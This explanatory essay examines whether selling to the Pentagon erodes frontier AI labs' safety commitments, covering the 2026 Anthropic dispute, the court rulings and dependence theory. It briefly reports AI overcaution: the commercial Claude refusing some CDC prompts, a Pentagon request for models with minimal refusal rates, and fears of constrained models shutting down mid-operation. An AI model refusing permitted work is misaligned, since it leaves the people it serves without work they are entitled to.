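# When Selling to Powerful Customers Erodes AI Labs' Safety Commitments and When It Preserves Them

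## Why AI labs sell to governments and what they promise to refuse

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Four American ones (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) have signed agreements with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also said publicly which military uses they oppose, chiefly domestic mass surveillance and weapons that fire without adequate human control. The labs mostly see no conflict between selling to the military and setting these limits. They argue that supplying the military gives them a chance to help shape how it uses AI, which they would lose by staying away. Critics expect the customer to influence the labs' limits instead.

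### What a lab sells, and how the sales grew

The simplest product AI labs sell to governments is a chat window where an officer or clerk can ask a model questions. A classified deployment takes more work because the model has to run on networks that carry secret information, often inside another contractor's software. Anthropic reported in July 2025 that its Claude models were working on classified networks through the data-analysis company Palantir, and that national security agencies were using Claude Gov, a version it had built for them.

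The labs also supply people and advice. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site obtained through a lawsuit. All four labs agreed to brief the Pentagon on their models' performance, join tabletop exercises (simulated crises that officials play through), forecast the risks of future models and comment on the department's AI strategy. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, adds company engineers who may work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations.

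Little of this trade existed before 2024. In 2018, Google left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage, after its employees protested (Urwin, *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*, 2026). OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024. By October of that year, OpenAI (2024) had described work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on defending computer networks, and with the US foreign aid agency on paperwork. Anthropic's first federal deployments date from about the same time. OpenAI then announced a partnership with the defence technology company Anduril and won its own Pentagon contract some months later, according to Newsio's *OpenAI wins $200 million U.S. defense contract* (2025).

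That contract came in June 2025. On 14 July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (*CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). Anthropic's was a two-year "other transaction agreement", which Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes as a flexible but binding way to fund research and prototypes outside some of the rules for ordinary contracts.

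The Pentagon can commit far less money than an agreement's ceiling allows. It legally committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing (Breaking Defense, 2025), and HigherGov's database entry for the contract, *HQ08832590012*, still showed a total of about $2 million at the end of March 2026. The later classified deals may be worth far more, and a public database may miss some of the money. Still, these first agreements look small compared with other sums at stake for the labs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party (Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). That is more than the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. Immediate revenue is therefore a poor explanation for why the labs wanted the work.

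Use grew much faster than the visible spending. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and 80,000 users. By June it had 1.5 million daily users, according to Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. The platform, which is open to 3 million personnel, added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok around the start of September, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. Later that month the Pentagon's top AI official said it had more than 2 million users in one week, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

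Anthropic was the first frontier lab on classified networks. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded an "any lawful use" clause, which would let the government use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic refused to drop its two exceptions, and the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion in September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In the meantime, OpenAI, xAI and Google signed classified deals, followed by Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors by September (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

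### The inside-influence argument and its critics

An inside-influence strategy means working with a powerful customer in the belief that doing so lets a supplier shape how the customer uses its product. The labs' first argument for it is that democracies need AI. Amodei writes of the "existential importance" of using it to defend them against autocratic adversaries. OpenAI adds, in its July 2026 principles for national security work, that a government without access to powerful AI will not understand it well enough to govern it.

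The customer's need alone would justify a sale by any lab, so the labs also argue that a careful supplier is better than a careless one. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims that the company's classified deal has more guardrails than any earlier agreement of its kind, including Anthropic's, and that other labs have weakened their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. Anthropic had said in 2025 that its safety testing and strict usage policies made Claude "uniquely suited" to sensitive national security work. One weakness of this argument is that both companies can sincerely believe it of themselves, so it only gives labs reasons to keep selling. Another is that nobody can observe what the customer would have done with a different supplier.

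The remaining claim, that selling to governments gives a company influence, is older than the frontier labs' contracts. In Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018), written while the company was bidding for a large Pentagon cloud project, its president Brad Smith argued that leaving the market would reduce Microsoft's chance to take part in the public debate about responsible use. "We think we'll be more persuasive if we're engaged than if we withdraw," he said in an interview that year (Cheddar's *Microsoft president*). But Smith was talking mostly about laws and public policy, and a company can argue for a law without selling to the agency it would bind. OpenAI's principles go further, listing contract negotiations and day-to-day operational work as ways the company will teach agencies what AI can do, what it cannot, and where it is not yet ready. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic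 oversight in national security*, published in August 2026, extended the offer to the bodies that supervise military and intelligence agencies.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asks for a veto over operations. Amodei says that Anthropic never objected to a particular military operation and that military decisions belong to the department. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that companies' role is to inform the most consequential decisions about government AI, not to make them alone. Both companies therefore claim influence over general limits and over how well officials understand the technology. Because this claim is modest, it is hard to refute or confirm.

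If a lab is easy to replace, its withdrawal will not stop the military from getting the technology, which supports staying, but the military also has less reason to listen to it. Anthropic's removal illustrates both points. The Pentagon moved most of its classified work to other vendors within months, and Michael said that some users preferred the new models. Michael also called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, so for a time the Pentagon had depended on Anthropic more than it wanted to. A lab can hope for influence while a customer depends on it, but the customer has good reason to end that dependence.

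The opposing view is that a lab's presence mainly lends the customer legitimacy and makes the lab dependent on the customer. A lab known for caution makes a military programme look careful, whatever the programme does, and each new deployment gives the lab more staff and more plans that assume the relationship will continue. Two critics quoted by The Intercept make parts of this case. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects to the clauses under which labs forecast the risks of their own products. She calls this a conflict of interest and says independent assessment would serve the public better. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, says the contracts show engineers working "in lockstep" with the department. She says this casts doubt on the limits the labs say they have placed on the department.

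Khlaaf's point is about who should judge the risks, so it stands whether or not any lab has given in to a customer. Goodfriend's evidence shows that labs and governments are close, which both sides accept, and the labs say this closeness is how they gain influence. To show that the labs' limits are illusory, a critic needs a case in which a lab dropped or ignored one because the customer wanted it to.

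### Limits on the customer and limits on the lab

A safety commitment is a lab's public promise about what it will do, or refuse to do, to prevent harm. Some commitments are use restrictions, which limit what a customer may do with a model. Anthropic's ban on mass domestic surveillance is a use restriction, and it is also a red line because Anthropic said it would not trade the ban away. Others are development commitments, which concern how the lab itself trains, tests or releases models. For example, OpenAI said with its classified deal that it would not give the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or models that had not gone through safety training. It also said it had stayed out of classified work earlier because its safeguards were not ready.

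Customers put pressure on use restrictions and development commitments in different ways. A use restriction binds the customer, who can read it in the contract, work out what they would lose by accepting it, and demand its removal. If the lab resists, the dispute tends to leave evidence, such as a public statement, a lost contract or a lawsuit. The customer may not care about development commitments, which bind the lab, but does want a model that refuses less or arrives sooner. The lab can provide one through a series of small technical decisions that outsiders don't see, without removing any clause from its commitments.

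In a contract document in early 2026, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would refuse military requests as seldom as possible (Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the department agreed to remove it. However, a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after Biddle's outlet had contacted OpenAI. If OpenAI's account is right, it rejected a demand about model behaviour and kept the contract, which is consistent with the inside-influence argument.

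In practice the two kinds of promise overlap, because a lab can enforce a use restriction by training the model to refuse. The D.C. Circuit treated both the bans in Anthropic's contract and the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude as grounds for the Pentagon's doubts about the product. Google's classified deal suggests that a lab can keep a use restriction in its contract while giving the customer control over a technical means of enforcing it. According to press reports that Urwin summarises, the agreement states limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons but requires Google to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. A lab's firmness about use restrictions is therefore weak evidence of its firmness about development commitments, and vice versa.

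### Accommodation, capture and the range between

A supplier accommodates a customer when it changes its terms or conduct to meet the customer's demand but keeps the power to refuse. It is captured once its decisions about its own limits follow the customer's interest instead of its stated commitments. Every supplier accommodates its customers to some extent, so evidence of accommodation alone is not enough to determine whether a lab has lost its independence.

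In 1991, the management scholar Christine Oliver listed five ways organisations respond to outside pressure, ranging from passive conformity to active resistance. The labs' dealings with the Pentagon include examples of all five.

| Response | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acquiescence | Accept the demand as it stands | Google's reported duty to adjust safety filters at the government's request |
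| Compromise | Accept part of it and bargain over the rest | OpenAI's acceptance of "all lawful purposes" while keeping control of its safety stack (the trained refusals, filters and monitoring around a model) |
| Avoidance | Stay out of the demand's reach | OpenAI's earlier decision to hold back from classified work |
| Defiance | Refuse openly, or contest the demand | Anthropic's refusal of February 2026 and the lawsuits that followed |
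| Manipulation | Try to change the demand or the party making it | OpenAI's request that the Pentagon offer its terms to every lab |

Manipulation, in Oliver's sense, includes ordinary persuasion and lobbying. Labs that pursue the inside-influence strategy are betting that manipulation will work. Accommodation covers compromise, and also acquiescence on a particular point as long as the lab could still refuse the next demand.

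The labels fit individual decisions better than whole companies. Within about a month, OpenAI compromised on the lawful-use clause, refused the clause on refusal rates (by its own account), and tried to change the Pentagon's terms for its competitors. Anthropic refused only two uses out of a very wide range, though it looks like the plain case of defiance. It had agreed to build prototypes tuned on military data and had offered joint research to make autonomous weapons more reliable, which the department did not take up.

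A changed policy does not by itself show capture. In October 2024 OpenAI's usage policies barred anyone from using its technology to develop weapons. Its principles of July 2026 do not categorically rule out help with military targeting, though they call for closer scrutiny of systems that perform critical targeting functions. OpenAI attributes the change to new capabilities, better safeguards and a different threat environment. That may well be true, but a captured company would give the same explanation, so it is weak evidence either way. Revisions can also make terms stricter. On 2 March 2026, two days after publishing its classified deal, OpenAI announced added wording that forbids deliberately tracking Americans, including through data bought from commercial brokers. A lab can also leave its policy unchanged but interpret it as the customer prefers.

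Better evidence comes from what a lab does when refusing is expensive. Anthropic lost the customer by refusing, which is strong evidence that it could still say no in February 2026. OpenAI's rejection of the refusal-rate clause is weaker evidence, even if the company's account is accurate, because the Pentagon withdrew the request and signed anyway.

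## What a government can do to a supplier that refuses its terms

A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else. The Pentagon did that to Anthropic, but in February and March 2026 the government went well beyond ending the contract. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In August, a federal judge in California struck down most of these measures as unlawful retaliation. A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the one designation under its jurisdiction.

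### How the talks broke down

The fullest record of the talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin reviewed the emails and sworn statements. In autumn 2025, while the two sides were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's military policy was already looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance,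 after 18 months of vetting, while both bans were in force.

From December to early March, Amodei and Emil Michael traded draft contract language by email. Amodei argued mainly from how the models behave. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On 15 January he sent a detailed proposal for guardrails. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong vendor.

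Anthropic showed some flexibility even on the two bans. Michael testified that at a meeting on 4 December the company's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. He called this an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin described it as an offer to permit exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other say over operations. Both descriptions fit the facts, because an exception procedure loosens a ban but also makes an officer in the middle of an operation wait for a company's answer. A commander might well prefer a flat ban, because staff can plan around it.

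Two events in January made agreement harder. On 3 January American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the press later reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's part in the operation. Michael wrote that an executive's questions to a contractor "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeal ruling, notes that Anthropic attributed the episode to a misunderstanding. The evidence before Lin did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designations that the company did not object to it.

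Then on 9 January Hegseth issued a memo on AI strategy, with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The memo gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's contracts for AI services. The Pentagon had until then been arguing only with Anthropic, over two clauses, but now an exception for Anthropic would have weakened the Pentagon's bargaining position with every other lab.

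### The ultimatum and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them and who would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Heck said he did not mention the models being unsafe or open to tampering.

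Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. Trump posted his order to federal agencies at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. A little over an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth posted his own, accusing the company of "arrogance and betrayal". He directed the Pentagon to designate it and barred anyone who does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He also required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

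The paperwork came afterwards. Michael, who had been negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page risk memo on Monday, 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received them on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal.

### What each legal tool requires and how far it reaches

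The measures that Hegseth and Trump threatened or took differ a great deal in their legal basis and in whom they touch.

| Measure | What it requires | Whom it binds | Reach beyond the Pentagon's own purchases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ending the contract | Ordinary procurement rules | The supplier | None |
| Defense Production Act (threatened only) | A need for the product in national defence | The supplier, which must fill the order | Government orders can go ahead of other customers' |
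| Section 3252 (enacted 2010) | A risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system; no less intrusive measure; notice to Congress | The supplier, and contractors who work on those systems | Contractors' work on sensitive military systems, but not their other business |
| Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | A risk that "any person" will manipulate a product so as to deny its function; advance notice unless the matter is urgent | The supplier, and contractors who use the product in Pentagon work | Contractors' systems; heads of other agencies hold the same power over their own purchases |
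| Trump's order of 27 February | He cited no statute | Every federal agency | The whole federal government |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | No statute supports it, as the government later conceded | Every company that does business with the military | All dealings with Anthropic, including those unrelated to defence |

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and presidents have used it to make companies accept and prioritise defence orders. Hegseth wanted to make a company sell on terms it had rejected, which is a less usual demand. A lab could easily obey an order to drop two contract clauses, but an order to retrain a model so that it refuses less would affect the lab's commitments about how it develops models. Because the government never invoked the Act, neither court had to decide whether it allows either kind of order.

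Lin was only partly right that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other. One treats Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treats it as a danger, but a government could sincerely believe both, because an unreliable supplier is more dangerous when its product is essential. However, a government that feared deliberate sabotage would hardly force the suspected saboteur to keep supplying it, and Hegseth's post required six more months of service.

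The two supply chain laws have different targets. Congress wrote Section 3252 because it worried that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The 2018 Act uses broader language. It also requires a company to bring its challenge in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Because of this separate route to court, Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in Washington and one in California.

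Hegseth's ban on commercial activity had the weakest legal basis and the widest reach. It could still frighten companies, because the Pentagon can quietly deny new contracts to firms that ignore it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's measures. One partner moved a project for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency, to a competitor's model.

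Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures, if left in place, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". By that estimate, the Pentagon agreement, capped at $200 million, was a small part of what the company stood to lose by refusing. The government answered that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended the measures in March, so the spring figures do not show how the measures would have affected revenue.

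### Two courts, two results

Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. From then on, Anthropic could sell to most of the government but not to the Pentagon.

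In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin set aside the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban, and blocked agencies from carrying out Trump's order. She rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She left the Pentagon free to choose its AI vendors and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

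The two courts do not strictly conflict on the meaning of "supply chain risk", because they were reading different laws. Lin held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks, and that a vendor does not become an adversary by "stubbornly" insisting on contract terms. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under that narrower definition, but held that "manipulate" in the 2018 Act requires no bad motive. The majority wrote that the Act's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", although it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

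Henderson read the same law differently. The verb "manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she concluded that those terms limit it to subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. In a related criticism, the law professor Kevin Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words describe other threats.

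The majority has a fair point about the text, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010. But every lab shapes its models' behavior through training, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. If training alone counts as manipulation, the secretary could designate any AI supplier, and in practice he is most likely to choose those that refuse his terms.

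The technical dispute concerned two risks that the government had not distinguished. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic answered with sworn evidence that it cannot access a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, cannot see the prompts, and can change the model only by training a new one. The government offered nothing to rebut this. A week after making the claim, Michael stopped repeating it and turned to the other risk, that Anthropic might train unwanted behaviour into a later version.

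Lin thought the Pentagon could manage that risk because it tests each new version and decides when to deploy it. The D.C. Circuit replied that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The appeal judges have the stronger argument here, because a customer that turns down every update soon has an outdated model, and testing can miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances. Katsas and Rao had raised the same concern at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said. But the concern applies to models from any lab, so it does not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

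Both courts accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety, but they disagreed about whether the government acted against the company because of it. Lin found that this speech was a substantial reason for the punishment, citing Hegseth's and Trump's posts and Michael's memo, which said the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The D.C. Circuit found no causal link and held that the Pentagon had acted on the company's "refusal to assent to a contract term". It had already said that the refusal prompted the designation in its April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints.

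The ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's view of what triggered the exclusion. Hegseth delivered it before Amodei's statement of 26 February, and Anthropic could apparently have avoided the threat by signing. The breadth of the measures that followed supports Lin, because a disagreement over military contract terms does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to drop Claude or why a defence contractor could not buy it for unrelated work. Lin was also judging those wider measures, whereas the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion. Anthropic probably lost the Pentagon's business because it refused the terms, and the public argument probably made the punishment worse.

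If that is right, labs have an incentive to defend their red lines in private. Outsiders would then struggle to tell a lab that held firm from one that gave way, because public statements are much of their evidence.

The courts also differed on procedure. Both laws require the government to consider less intrusive measures. Under Section 3252, Lin found only boilerplate about such measures. She also found that the official negotiating the contract had written the risk assessment, a task the Pentagon's rules assign to its intelligence chief. She held that nothing justified acting before Anthropic could respond. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over a slow inquiry into each contractor's use of Claude. It treated any failure to give advance notice as harmless, because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, let it reply and rejected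 its objections on 3 June. A supplier in Anthropic's position can therefore be excluded for three months before its objections are answered.

### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed the request and warned that the decision will "threaten all defense contractors".

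The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a weak basis for a forecast. The exclusion remains in force for now, and further appeals in the two cases could take years.

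The ruling already affects companies that are not in a dispute with the Pentagon. The technology trade association CCIA complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Lin struck down Hegseth's order to that effect, but cautious contractors may now do much the same by choice.

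The government has continued to deal with Anthropic despite the designation. In April the company announced a programme to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and the press reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use the model. Lin took this as evidence that nobody really believed in the sabotage risk. It also suggests that a supplier with a good enough product keeps some bargaining power even after a designation.

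### Who should decide what the military may lawfully do

America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises the pro-Trump think tank's brief, the only one from an outside group on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. The think tank argues that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. Voters can remove a government and Congress and the courts can restrain it, but they have no such control over a company's usage policy, which the company can rewrite when it likes. And if each supplier set its own bans, a commander would have to know which missions each model could be used for. This case for the Pentagon does not depend on whether its officials behaved well in February.

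The institute also argues that a vendor able to withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing important operations to fail. There was a small civilian precedent in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice. A unit in combat, unlike a public health office, may not be able to wait for such a fix.

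Anthropic does not dispute that the government makes military decisions. It argues first that its model is not good enough for autonomous weapons, a question on which a supplier has some expertise. An aircraft maker can likewise certify a plane only for certain conditions without claiming authority over the air force. The Pentagon can still reply that it should decide how much unreliability to accept, as it does with other weapons. It runs its own tests and knows more than Anthropic about a commander's alternatives.

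The surveillance ban is harder to defend on technical grounds. Amodei did worry that Claude would gather more than its user intended, but his main claim is that the law has fallen behind what AI can do, which is a political judgement. He may well be right, and a company may decline to sell for political reasons. It is harder to see why the company's view should bind an elected government that disagrees, unless both sides have freely agreed to it as a term.

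Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon switch vendors. Refusing to sell for two purposes is not a veto while the customer can go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did with its classified work. The offer therefore addresses the democratic objection, that a private company shouldn't overrule an elected government, better than it addresses the operational one, because changing suppliers takes months and a refusal in the field would matter at once. The offer also works only if the government lets a supplier leave without penalizing it further.

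Henderson warned in her dissent that if it does not, whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's terms or "risk being designated a national security threat". Under that threat, a lab could keep a stricter limit than the law's only as long as the secretary tolerated it, and any firm limit would have to come from Congress. The Pentagon's defenders would say that Congress should set such limits. Until it does, only the existing statutes, which Amodei thinks AI has overtaken, would firmly limit the surveillance of Americans.

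## How dependence decides who gives way

When the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum, Anthropic wanted a growing share of government business, and the Pentagon had no other frontier model on its classified networks. A theory from 1960s sociology gives a simple account of who should give way when each side depends on the other. It explains much of what happened in 2026, but it works less well if we measure a lab's dependence only by the size of its contract.

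### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling a person or group "powerful" in general, because someone who dominates one party may be subservient to another. He treated power as a property of a relationship. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and it equals B's dependence on A:

Power of A over B = dependence of B on A

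Power of B over A = dependence of A on B

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A controls and falls with how easily B can find another source and switch to it. A home builder, for example, depends more on a lender if he badly wants the house and few other lenders have money available.

Emerson assumed the equation rather than deriving it from experiments, and he left it to later research to work out how the two parts of dependence combine. The equation implies that power can go unnoticed, because it shows only when one side demands something the other resists. It also implies that when two parties depend heavily on each other, their power does not cancel out, and each can still exert a lot of control over the other.

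Emerson thought lopsided relationships were unstable, and he described two ways they change. In one, "cost reduction", the weaker party changes its values so that meeting the demand hurts less. The imbalance remains, so the weaker party is still exposed to the next demand. A lab would be doing this if, after a customer objected to a restriction, it came to believe the restriction had never mattered much. This is one route to capture, and the lab's staff would find it hard to notice because they would sincerely think they had changed their minds.

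The alternative is to change who depends on whom. Emerson listed four ways to do this, and each has a rough counterpart in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

| Way to reduce the imbalance | What a lab could do | What happened in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Want the other side's goods less | Plan to do without the customer | Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch vendors |
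| Find other sources of those goods | Sell to more customers elsewhere | Anthropic expected most of its revenue from outside the public sector |
| Make the other side want more from the relationship | Offer a better product | The National Security Agency reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the designation |
| Deny the other side alternatives | Refuse the same terms as rival labs | OpenAI, xAI and Google signed classified deals |

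Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik built a theory of firms on similar ideas in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argue that an organisation tends to comply with an outsider that controls a resource it needs, can decide who gets that resource, and has few competitors in supplying it. The share of a company's sales that goes to one customer is therefore a natural first measure of its dependence on that customer.

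### What refusing costs a lab

A worked example shows why that measure can mislead. Suppose a government asks a lab to drop a use restriction. Let C be everything the lab would lose by agreeing, including staff who would leave, customers who would trust it less, and the value its leaders place on keeping their word. G is the value of the contract, L is the loss from a threatened penalty, and q is the chance that the penalty sticks. If refusing would end the contract and bring on the penalty, the lab should keep its restriction when

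C > G + qL

Suppose a contract is worth $200 million and the lab faces no penalty for refusing the government's demand. The lab refuses if dropping its restriction would cost it more than $200 million. If the government then threatens a penalty that would cost the lab $2 billion and has an even chance of surviving in court, the threshold rises to $200 million + 0.5 × $2 billion, or $1.2 billion. A lab that estimates that dropping the restriction would cost it $500 million would refuse without the threat but give in with it.

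The penalty accounts for five sixths of the new threshold. Each ten-point rise in q adds $200 million to the threshold, as much as the contract itself, so the lab's guess about how judges will rule can matter more than what the contract pays.

The formula leaves out some losses. A penalty that a court strikes down still does damage while it is in force. The lab may also lose later contracts by refusing, and their value belongs in G.

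It also assumes that giving in removes the threat. If the lab may still suffer the penalty after complying, with probability r, the threshold becomes G + (q − r)L. With r at 0.3, it falls from $1.2 billion to $600 million. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government told Judge Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever contractual rights the department had. She took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have spared the company. Hegseth had presented the choice differently at the time, so Anthropic probably expected that signing would protect it. But if a government punishes suppliers after they comply, its later threats will work less well.

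The model's weakness is that nobody can measure C directly, so any refusal can be explained by saying that C must have been high. The model is more useful for comparing decisions by the same lab. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its military restrictions when the Pentagon asked, but kept two despite a much larger threat. It told the court that giving up the limits it considered essential would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A company that fully means this would keep the restriction no matter what it lost, as the term "red line" implies.

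### What pressing costs the customer

Suppose a customer such as the Pentagon gains V if the lab gives in and loses S by replacing the lab if it refuses, where S includes delays and any period with a weaker model. If p is the chance that the lab gives in, pressing the lab is worthwhile when pV > (1 − p)S, or equivalently when p > S/(V + S).

Suppose V is $100 million. If no other lab will accept the Pentagon's terms, S, the cost of replacing this one, might be $400 million, and the Pentagon should press only if it is more than 80% sure of success. Once rivals have accepted, S might drop to $50 million, and the Pentagon should press if its chance of success is above one in three. Each lab that agrees to "any lawful use" therefore makes it cheaper to press the others. Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that he had many other vendors, and Scientific American noted that OpenAI announced its classified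 deal within hours of the blacklisting.

A customer may even gain from being refused, if punishing one supplier frightens the rest. On 16 February, eleven days before the deadline, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) cited a person familiar with the talks who said senior defence officials had long been frustrated with Anthropic and welcomed the chance to "pick a public fight". Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of the company. Trade associations told her their members feared similar treatment.

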